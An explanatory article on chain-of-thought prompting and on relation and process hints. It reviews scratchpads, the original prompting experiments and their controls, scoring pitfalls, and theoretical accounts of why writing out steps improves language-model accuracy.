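# Chain-of-thought prompting and hints about relations or thinking processes

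## Prompts, written reasoning and two kinds of hint

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed the technique under that name and ran the first experiments with it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A prompt that only asks for steps lets the model choose which ones to write. Other researchers have added hints about the problem itself, such as the relation it depends on or the way a person would solve it. Such hints take little effort to write and could plausibly help, but showing that they do is harder, because a hint also makes the prompt longer, usually comes with a request for steps, and sometimes contains part of the answer.

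### How a prompt steers the text

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Liu and Chu (2026) describe the computation in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, in which each position can use only the text to its left. It uses the result at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks either the most probable token ("greedy decoding") or a random one, weighted by the probabilities. The model adds this token to the text and repeats the whole computation for each further token.

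Every word of the prompt can therefore influence every probability. Suppose a model gives "seven" a probability of 0.41 and "nine" 0.39. A rewording that moves 0.03 from "seven" to "nine" changes the answer. It also affects later tokens, because the model computes each one from the text so far, including the token it just chose. Written steps influence the answer in the same way, since each step becomes input for everything after it.

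One might still expect two prompts with the same meaning to produce the same probabilities. Liu and Chu explain why they need not. Write h₀ and h₁ for the model's internal representations of two wordings, and π(y | h) for the probability of the next token y. Then, to a first approximation,

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The left side is the difference the wording makes. The right side is the distance between the two representations multiplied by how steeply the log probability responds to a change in the representation. If the model placed prompts with similar meanings close together, as an image classifier does with pictures of the same class, the distance would shrink and the probabilities would have to be close. According to Liu and Chu, language models spread such prompts apart instead. A large bound allows a difference but doesn't guarantee one. But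 adding a hint is a bigger change than rewording, so we should expect it to alter the output, whatever the hint says.

Most of the vocabulary for prompts comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt, such as "Translate 'cheese' into French", gives an instruction without any solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples, or demonstrations, before the question. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, illustrates this with "2+2: four", "4+5: nine" and then "8+0:", which the model has to complete. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training.

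A plain prompt gives only the task and the answer format, such as "How many legs do three spiders have? Reply with a number." It may also include demonstrations that show answers but no reasoning, a version Wei and colleagues call "standard prompting". A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning text before the final answer, as in "A spider has eight legs. Three times eight is 24. The answer is 24."

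There are two common ways to get a model to write a chain of thought. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) describes the few-shot method, in which each demonstration is a triple (input, chain of thought, output) instead of a pair (input, output), and the model continues the pattern. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the demonstrations and placed the sentence "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin. After that sentence, the model is more likely to continue with a first step than with a bare number. The term "chain of thought" can mislead because it refers to text, and *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns against treating that text as a faithful record of the model's internal computation.

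### One problem, four prompts

Six gears stand in a row, each meshing with the next, and the first turns clockwise. Does the sixth turn (A) clockwise or (B) counterclockwise? A researcher could ask a model this question in at least four ways.

| Prompt | Text added to the question |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None |
| Request for steps | "Let's think step by step." |
| Relation hint | "The problem turns on the relation 'turns the opposite way to', which holds between gears that touch." |
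| Process hint | "Trace the motion along the row, as a person might with a finger, and write down each gear's direction before going on to the next." |

The right answer is B. With the plain prompt, the model has to produce the letter at once. When asked for steps, it computes the letter from a text that includes what it has just written about the gears, whether or not that reasoning is sound. The relation hint gives the relation the problem depends on, so someone who had never seen two gears mesh could now solve it. It leaves open how to use that fact. The solver can alternate directions along the row, or notice that all the even-numbered gears turn in the opposite direction to the first. The process hint gives an order of work but no mechanics, so the solver still has to know what one gear does to its neighbour.

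The relation hint in the table contains part of the solution, while the process hint only describes how to proceed. This is usually the case, but it depends on the wording. "Start by writing that gear 2 turns counterclockwise" is phrased as a process hint but supplies the first step of the solution. "Look for the relation between neighbouring gears" mentions a relation but reveals very little of the solution. When reading an experiment, it helps to consider how much a solver could work out from the hint alone.

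Researchers who use hints in training have graded them by how much of the solution they reveal. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt for writing three hints per problem, from a pointer to the key concept up to detailed guidance. The hints must never include the final answer, but the hint writer sees the full solution, so even the mildest hint may carry over something from it. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) uses five levels, from abstract concepts through a first concrete step to the complete solution. When a hint gives most or all of the solution, a correct answer mostly shows that the model can copy or finish a solution rather than find one.

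It also matters who writes the hint. A supplied hint comes from a person or the dataset, so somebody must have analysed the problem before the model sees it. The model writes a self-generated hint in an earlier step. For the gears, the prompt might read: "First name the relation between neighbouring gears that matters here, then solve the problem." This method can be used on new problems because nobody has to know the relation in advance. But if the model writes that touching gears turn the same way, it then uses that mistake to compute the answer.

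*Hint-before-Solving Prompting* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2024) tests both hints that a model writes for itself and hints supplied to it. For the first kind, the model writes the hint and the solution either in a single output or in two separate stages. For the second, GPT-4 writes hints for weaker models. These hints can contain knowledge that the weaker model lacks, so any gain combines the benefit of having a hint with the benefit of GPT-4's help. *H²R* (2026) studies a similar case, in which the hints are solutions to easier sub-questions. It compares solutions from a stronger model with known correct ones to see how much depends on the quality of the hint.

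### Reading the scores

Most experiments on prompting report accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's final answer matches the reference answer. Many use multiple-choice questions, which *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) counts among the most widely used tasks for evaluating language models. Random guessing among K options gives an average accuracy of 1/K, called the chance level, which is 50% for the gear question and 25% for a question with four options. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, corrects for this. If a is the accuracy and c the chance level, the corrected score is (a − c)/(1 − c), which is 1 when every answer is correct and on average 0 for guessing. An accuracy of 62.5% becomes 0.5 when there are four options and 0.25 when there are two.

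Gains in accuracy can be reported in percentage points or in relative terms, and the two are easy to confuse. A rise from 40% to 50% is 10 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms, and removes a sixth of the errors. A rise from 80% to 90% is also 10 points but only 12.5% in relative terms, even though it removes half of the errors. Relative figures can make a gain from a low starting point look large. For example, going from 2% to 4% doubles the accuracy but adds only two correct answers per hundred. Published labels are not always reliable, since Fu and colleagues use "relative" for plain differences between two accuracies. A gain of 3 points also means little by itself on a test of 100 questions, where the standard error is about 5 points when accuracy is near 50%.

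A program usually marks the answers. Under exact-match scoring, it compares the model's answer with the reference string, and a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. *PoTRE* (2026) lists such rejected answers, including 7/5 where the reference was 1.4 and "Option I" where it was "I". *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test, has a strict scorer that gives zero to any response without a well-formed answer tag, and a more lenient one that then looks for a bare letter or an explicit phrase. Lenient rules are risky too. For example, Kojima and colleagues take the first number in the model's answer text, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375.

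A hint can change the form of an answer as well as its substance. Suppose a model answers "B" to the plain prompt but ends with "so the last gear goes counterclockwise" when given the process hint. A strict scorer that expects a letter would mark the hinted answer wrong even though it is correct. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring, and they recommend having another language model judge whether an answer means the same as the reference. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats the sensitivity as well documented. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Liu and Chu's inequality concerns the probabilities of single tokens, which can shift a good deal without making a right answer wrong.

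### What a hinted prompt has to beat

Suppose a model scores higher on the gear question with the process hint than with the plain prompt. The hint tells the model to write down each gear's direction, so it also draws out a chain of thought, and the written steps may account for the whole gain. Measuring what the hint adds requires comparing it with an unhinted chain of thought, using the same model and question but with "Let's think step by step" in place of the hint. If one prompt has demonstrations, the other needs them too. Reasoning models are trained to produce a long chain of thought without being asked, so for them the plain prompt can serve as the unhinted comparison.

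Even then, the hinted prompt is longer and more specific, and it may be clearer about the form of the answer. A control prompt keeps one or more of those features but omits the element being tested. For the gears, a control for length might read: "Look over the question with care, consider all six gears, and give one clear answer in the form requested." *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses control prompts that contain no persuasion strategy but ask for the same two stages of work as the prompts that name one, and are longer than those prompts are on average. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise compares its reminder about a specific bias with a generic reminder of about the same length.

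Another control keeps the hint sentence but changes its content. One could tell the model that the gear problem depends on the relation "is made of the same metal as", which is irrelevant, or "turns the same way as", which is false. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) tested irrelevant and misleading instructions in this way. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) states the assumption behind the test, which is that models should do much better with instructive prompts than with irrelevant or misleading ones if they use instructions as people are supposed to. However, a true hint may lead to better results than a false one only because the false one makes results worse. That would show that the model uses the content of the hint, but not that the true hint is better than none.

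Testing the effect of written steps requires separate controls, and Wei and colleagues designed three. The first replaces the steps with one dot for each character in the equation that solves the problem, so the model has extra tokens to compute with but writes no reasoning. The second has the model write only the equation. The third puts the chain of thought after the answer, so the answer can't depend on it.

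*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) applies a two-step test to program repair, where a model gets information about its failed attempt and tries again. The information must first do better than no intervention, and then better than a placebo that keeps the form of the message but removes the relevant content. If it passes only the first step, İşcan attributes the gain to form. Every condition gets four attempts per task. Similarly, when a self-generated hint takes an extra call to the model, the unhinted prompt should get a comparable allowance of text or attempts.

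A fair comparison also requires equal effort on the wording of the hint and the baseline. A researcher who tries twenty phrasings of a hint, keeps the best, and compares it with a single phrasing of the baseline will probably find a gain even if the hint has no effect. To guard against this, researchers can try several phrasings of both and choose among them using questions that aren't in the final test.

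## The original chain-of-thought experiments

Before 2022, researchers who wanted a language model to write out intermediate steps usually trained it to do so. Wei and colleagues trace the idea of solving math word problems through explanations in ordinary language to Ling and colleagues (2017), who trained a model from scratch to do this. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) was the closest forerunner of chain-of-thought prompting.

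### Scratchpads

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer immediately, it can't do more computation for a hard sum than for an easy one. Nye and colleagues therefore had the model write intermediate steps before answering, in a space they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the steps follow the method taught in school. The model adds 9 and 7 to get 16, writes 6 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 86.

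They fine-tuned models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, training them further on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models learned to add with the scratchpad, but even the largest model failed when trained on answers alone. On sums of nine and ten digits, which were longer than any in the training examples, the scratchpad models improved with size, while the models trained on answers alone failed. When prompted with four demonstrations instead of fine-tuned, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 20.1% of a set of polynomials correctly with the scratchpad and 8.8% without it.

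The scratchpad didn't always help. In another experiment, the model had to predict the output of real Python programs, and the scratchpad version first wrote out each executed line and the values of the variables. After fine-tuning on 374 programming tasks, the scratchpad version solved 5.1% of the test tasks and the direct version solved 10.3%. The scratchpad version did better only after Nye and colleagues added about 17,000 more programs to the training data, when it solved 17.3% and the direct version solved 5.1%.

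Scratchpads also give a model more information during training than answers alone. To check whether this explained the gain on addition problems, Nye and colleagues further trained scratchpad-trained models to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit, which suggests that the gain came from writing out the steps. But the scratchpad also specifies a method, including where to put the carried digit. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of writing out steps from the benefit of having a good procedure to follow, and neither do the prompting experiments.

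### Demonstrations that include the reasoning

Wei and colleagues changed only the demonstrations in the prompt, not the model's weights. One demonstration is about a server room with nine computers, where five more arrive every day from Monday to Thursday. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 29. The chain-of-thought prompt gives the steps before the answer: there were originally nine computers, five a day for four days makes 20 more, and 9 + 20 is 29. Eight such examples precede each new question. Both prompts contain the same questions and answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of the chains.

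One of the co-authors wrote the eight chains by hand, without tuning them. The team used these eight for four of its five sets of math word problems, and four different demonstrations for the fifth, AQuA, which consists of multiple-choice algebra questions. The best-known set, GSM8K, has 1,319 grade-school problems that take several steps. Five further tests covered common sense, including yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, and judgements on whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The two symbolic tasks were joining the last letters of the words in a name, and working out whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't.

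The five model families were OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex (a model for programming) and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K in percent, leaving out a few of the smaller models. The GPT-3 sizes are presumed.

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With chains | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
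| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

Chain-of-thought prompting made the smallest models slightly worse. According to Wei and colleagues, these models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did not reach an answer that a program could read. The team concluded that the technique only helps at around 100 billion parameters, but their results fit that threshold loosely. PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained 20 points, more than twice as much as LaMDA with 137 billion.

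Training also affects performance. Kojima and colleagues later tested two versions of the largest GPT-3 model, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, with eight chain-of-thought demonstrations. The two are presumably the same size but had different fine-tuning data. The older version scored 36.8% and the newer one 93.0% on MultiArith, a set of 600 word problems that need several steps. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in the table is the newer version, while the smaller GPT-3 models are from the older generation, so some of the apparent effect of size in that family may come from better training.

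The gain also depended on the problem. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 90.9% to 88.8% on questions that need a single arithmetic operation, but raised it from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith. On AQuA, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters fell from 25.5% to 20.6%, about the score expected from guessing among five options. Results on common-sense tasks were mixed. The largest PaLM rose from 80.5% to 95.4% on the sports sentences, but only from 78.1% to 79.9% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA.

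The symbolic tasks produced the most striking results. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy at joining the last letters of two-word names from 7.6% to almost 100%. The model also reached 63.0% on four-word names, although its demonstrations only had two-word names. Wei and colleagues call these toy tasks because the demonstrations contain the entire solution and the model only has to repeat the same steps with new names.

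In the coin demonstrations, the chain counts the flips and checks whether the number is odd or even. Its writer could instead have followed the coin from one person to the next. Nearly all the CommonsenseQA demonstrations state what kind of thing the answer must be and then rule out the options that don't fit. So a demonstration with a chain partly serves as a process hint, by example rather than by description. In a preliminary experiment, the team tried to get models to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors failed to write chains that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. All three were asking for steps, so the difference must lie in which steps they showed.

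Wei and colleagues also read some of the chains that LaMDA wrote for GSM8K. Of 50 chains with a correct answer, all but one or two were sound. Of 50 with a wrong answer, 8% contained only an arithmetic error, 16% had a wrong number in otherwise correct reasoning, and 22% were missing one step. The remaining 54% would have needed substantial repair, mostly because the model had misread the situation. Passing the equations to an external calculator raised LaMDA's score only from 14.3% to 17.8%, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. A right answer is better evidence of sound reasoning on GSM8K than on multiple-choice questions, because a model rarely guesses a free-form number correctly but can easily reach the right letter through bad reasoning.

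### What the control prompts rule out

Wei and colleagues used three control prompts to test simpler explanations for the gain. The following scores are percentages for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters. SVAMP is a set of word problems with varied structure, and MAWPS is a collection of mostly easier ones.

| Text the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 |
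| Chain, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then chain | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 0.0 |

A chain of thought contains the equation to be solved, and prompting for that equation alone produced 5.6 of the 7.2 points gained on SVAMP. It produced about half of the gain on MAWPS and none on GSM8K, where the wording is harder to turn into a formula. In one problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for an equation, LaMDA multiplied the 25% by the 20 minutes and answered 6. With a chain, it first worked out that the player scored 5 points in the second period, then added the 4 from the first to get 9.

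The dots, which add tokens but no reasoning, barely changed the scores. This shows that a short stretch of empty text isn't enough to raise them. It doesn't rule out that a longer stretch would help, because Wei and colleagues matched the number of dots to the length of the equation rather than to the much longer chain of thought.

When the demonstrations put the chain of thought after the answer, the model still reads all the reasoning. If the worked examples helped only by making the model recall relevant knowledge, the gain should remain, but it disappeared. So for these tasks and models, the model has to write the steps before the answer to get the gain. None of the three controls tested whether the steps have to be correct. Other researchers tested this later by putting wrong reasoning into the demonstrations.

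The team also tested how much the results depend on who writes the chains. Two more co-authors, B and C, wrote their own chains for the same eight questions, and A, who had written the original chains, wrote a second, terser set. Because all three knew the experiment's purpose, the team also drew three random sets of eight examples from the GSM8K training data, where crowd workers had written the solutions. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 14.3% with A's original chains, 15.5% with B's, 17.6% with C's and 11.1% with the terse set. It scored 12.6% or 12.7% with the crowd workers' examples. Every set beat the 6.5% for answers alone, so the benefit doesn't depend on one writer's style.

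The spread in scores is still large compared with the effect. Scores with the terse set and with C's chains differ by 6.5 points, while the original gain was 7.8. On the coin task, scores ranged from 99.6% with A's chains to 71.4% with C's. If adding a hint to a chain-of-thought prompt improves the score by three or four points, a different author might have produced the same improvement without any hint.

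### "Let's think step by step"

Wei and colleagues didn't report scores for prompts without demonstrations, so it was unclear how much of the gain required worked examples. Kojima and colleagues used only the sentence "Let's think step by step" and prompted the model twice. In response to the first prompt, the model wrote a chain of thought. The second prompt contained the question, the sentence, that chain and the beginning of a final sentence, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed. The plain prompt had a similar answer phrase directly after the question. These are the scores of text-davinci-002, in percent.

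| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no demonstrations | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight demonstrations with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no demonstrations | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight demonstrations with chains | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Eight demonstrations with chains, plus the sentence | 92.8 | 51.5 |

On GSM8K, demonstrations with chains added 38.3 points to the plain prompt's score, and the sentence alone added 30.3. On both tests, the sentence produced about four fifths of the improvement that the demonstrations did. For this model, most of the benefit came from writing steps at all, and the rest came from the examples of how to write them. The sentence's share was smaller for weaker models. On GSM8K, the sentence raised PaLM with 62 billion parameters only from 7.0% to 10.5%, whereas Wei and colleagues' demonstrations raised it to 29.9%.

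Kojima and colleagues ran the comparison on twelve datasets. The sentence raised accuracy on working out dates (49.3% to 67.5%), tracking three objects as people swap them (31.3% to 52.4%) and joining the last letters of words (0.2% to 57.6%). It made little difference to arithmetic problems that don't need several steps. On CommonsenseQA, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model often ended its reasoning with several options instead of one.

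Some of the other gains came from the answer format. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy apparently rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but guessing gives about 50%, so the lower score mostly reflects unusable answers. When Kojima and colleagues shortened the answer phrase to "The answer is" for the plain prompt and "Therefore, the answer is" for the step-by-step prompt, the gain disappeared, with scores of 54.3% and 52.3% respectively. The same change cut the gain on the coin task from 79 points to 34. On MultiArith, a large gain remained, from 22.7% to 79.3%.

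Without an example to show where a solution should stop, the model sometimes kept calculating after it had reached the answer. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. The model correctly found that the ride cost 81 dollars, but then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he had spent on tickets and answered 36.

The comparison of wordings is the most relevant to hints. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen openings for the model's answer on MultiArith, again with text-davinci-002. The selection below includes all three kinds of opening: helpful, misleading and irrelevant.

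| Opening of the answer | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | Helpful | 78.7 |
| "First," | Helpful | 77.3 |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | Helpful | 72.2 |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | Helpful | 70.3 |
| "Let's think" | Helpful | 57.5 |
| "The answer is after the proof." | Helpful | 45.7 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | Misleading | 18.8 |
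| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | Misleading | 18.7 |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | Misleading | 9.3 |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | Irrelevant | 17.5 |
| "It's a beautiful day." | Irrelevant | 13.1 |
| None (plain prompt) | | 17.7 |

All nine helpful wordings beat the plain prompt by at least 28 points, while none of the seven misleading or irrelevant ones beat it by more than about one. The content of the added sentence therefore matters, but these controls can't separate the effect of a good instruction from the effect of the steps it draws out, since a remark about a restaurant doesn't prompt the model to write any steps. The comparison also has a small flaw, because the team ran the misleading and irrelevant wordings through OpenAI's service about three months after the helpful ones.

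The single word "First," did about as well as "Let's think step by step." The detective version is a rudimentary process hint, since it suggests whose way of thinking to imitate, and it scored 8 points lower than the same request without the detective. With 600 questions, each score has a standard error of just under 2 points, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The opening about the earth being round gives the model a fact to reason from, as a relation hint does, but the fact is useless, and the prompt got about half the plain prompt's score. These results cover one model on one dataset, and the comparison favors "Let's think step by step" because it was the best of sixteen wordings on these same questions. But they give no reason to assume that a more elaborate instruction works better than a simple one.

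A badly matched demonstration can be worse than no demonstration. When Kojima and colleagues gave the model chains from CommonsenseQA before MultiArith problems, it scored 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with chains from math problems and 78.7% with only the sentence "Let's think step by step." On AQuA, the same CommonsenseQA chains scored 31.9%, close to the 33.5% for the sentence alone. Kojima and colleagues attribute the difference to answer format, since AQuA and CommonsenseQA are both multiple choice. The way of reasoning in the examples may also matter, because ruling out options doesn't help with a problem that has none.

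*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced another way to improve the results, self-consistency, which leaves the prompt unchanged. The model writes several chains for the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words, and the most frequent final answer is selected. With 40 chains per question, this raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and that of Codex from 96.2% to 100% on MultiArith.

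### The same tests today

These scores are for models from 2022 and earlier, and newer models get close to full marks on the same tests. *VeRA* (2026), which presents a method for generating variants of test questions, includes results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. With one attempt at each of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, GPT-5 scored 96.66% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.12%. The two models missed 28 questions in common, and *VeRA* treats such shared misses as a rough sign that the question or its reference answer is faulty.

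GSM8K has been public since 2021, so models could have memorised some of it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested this with new problems of matching difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8% for some models, but many of the strongest showed minimal signs of memorisation. The variants in *VeRA* also suggest little memorisation by the two newer models. Each scored 98.56% on rewritten versions of the questions, higher than on the originals, and the number of questions both missed fell from 28 to 10.

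GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, so their scores aren't a modern equivalent of the 2022 scores from plain prompts. A different prompt could add at most about 3 points to either score on the original questions, and some of that gain would require matching errors in the answer key. Models at this level therefore can't repeat the 39-point gain that PaLM showed on GSM8K in 2022.

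## Why writing steps helps, and which parts of the text matter

The 2022 experiments showed that written steps can raise accuracy by tens of percentage points but didn't explain why. Researchers have since offered two main explanations, one based on how much a model can compute before it has to answer and the other on training data, in which related facts often appear in separate texts.

### Feeding results back into the model

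Nye and colleagues introduced the scratchpad because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed what this means for the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A longer question gets more total computation because the model processes every token, but it processes them in parallel, so the number of operations that can build on one another stays the same.

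Take 3 × (8 − (2 + 4)). The subtraction needs the result of the addition, and the multiplication needs the result of the subtraction. To answer at once, a model has to fit all three into successive layers. It may manage three such operations but not three hundred. Cleverer methods work on several parts of a long expression at once, but as far as anyone knows, the number of rounds they need still grows with its length. Feng and colleagues studied solutions that carry out one operation at a time and copy the rest:

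3 × (8 − (2 + 4)) = 3 × (8 − 6) = 3 × 2 = 6

Once the model has written "8 − 6", the 6 is part of its input, and the first layer can use it. Each step then takes only one operation and some copying, so the number of successive operations grows with the length of the text. Feng and colleagues call this an increase in the model's "effective depth".

They proved two theorems about such expressions. The first is that, for any fixed number of layers and any width that grows polynomially with the expression's length, there is a length at which a model answering directly can't solve every problem. The second is that a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can solve expressions of any length if it writes out the solution. (For systems of linear equations, four layers are enough.) The first theorem relies on a conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which is unproved but widely believed. Roughly, the conjecture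 is that some problems can be solved by circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input, but not by circuits with a fixed number of layers.

The second theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on these two tasks and two others, with a million examples per dataset. Three-layer models trained on written steps were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty. Models trained on answers alone mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with five layers.

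How many steps does a model need? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, answered this for a question of n tokens and a chain of t(n) tokens. Write TIME(t) for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) for those a transformer can solve with t written tokens. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

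TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

The left side means that one written token can do the work of one computer step. The right side limits how much more than that a transformer can compute with its tokens. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that it would help solve. A chain about as long as the question lets the model keep track of a changing state, such as the position of a ball under shuffled cups. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs assume a slightly idealised transformer, but the overall conclusion has held up. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results confine transformers without a chain of thought to TC⁰, and a chain takes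 them beyond it.

This account fits two of the earlier results. GPT-3 gained 58 points from chains on problems with several operations but nothing on problems with one. The rows of dots that Wei and colleagues used as a control didn't help, which makes sense because dots add places to compute but don't carry a result back to the first layer. But the theorems don't fully explain the gains on GSM8K, because its problems take only a handful of operations and large models have dozens of layers. Feng and colleagues point out that the theorems also don't explain how a prompt gets a model to write useful steps.

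### Linking facts that rarely appear together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) argues that writing steps helps when a model has to connect things that seldom appear together in its training data. Its example is a question about the climate of France's capital. The computation is trivial, but few texts mention France, its capital and the capital's climate together. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate. If the model first writes "the capital of France is Paris", it can use two connections that are common in its training data instead of a single rare one.

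In terms of probability, the model knows A and wants to estimate C. If all of A's influence on C runs through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

with the sum taken over the possible values of B. The model can learn both factors on the right even if A and C never occur together. Prystawski and colleagues proved that, in a simple version of this situation, going through B gives a less biased estimate. The direct estimate treats every value of C as equally likely. The estimate through B is a mixture, with weight λ on the true probability and 1 − λ on that uninformed guess, so its squared bias is (1 − λ)² times as large. If λ is 0.8, only 4% of the squared bias remains.

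They then trained small transformers on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1. In the main condition, each training sample listed a small cluster of variables that influence one another. In every world, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same sample, and the models were tested on predicting one member of such a pair from the other. They did this significantly better when they first wrote values for the variables in between. Writing values for randomly chosen other variables didn't help. Steps also made little difference when the training samples contained nearly all the variables, and they failed when the variables in each cluster had little influence on one another, because the model had no reliable links to chain together.

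In one version of the test, the researchers specified which variables the model should go through, and in another, the model selected them itself. It did about equally well in both. A relation hint resembles the first version because it names the missing link, so this result suggests that a model with the right training may not need one. However, real questions are less tidy, and Prystawski and colleagues consider their findings less applicable to prompts with demonstrations.

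### Demonstrations with bad reasoning

On both accounts, the model benefits from useful intermediate results in its own text. Neither account requires the demonstrations to contain good reasoning. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this by rewriting the eight math demonstrations from Wei and colleagues. (This is a different team from the one that introduced self-consistency.)

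In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid chain adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid chain computes that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 10 and 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. It starts from the facts in the question and ends with the right answer, but the steps between don't justify that answer.

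Other versions kept the logic but made the chain irrelevant or disordered. Some replaced the chain's numbers with random ones, or its wording with that of another problem, so that Leah's numbers appeared in a story about the length of Patricia's hair. Others shuffled the numbers, the wording or both. The table gives accuracy in percent on 800 GSM8K questions.

| Steps in the demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
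|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answers only) | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| Wording out of order | 25.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 63.9 |
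| Both out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |

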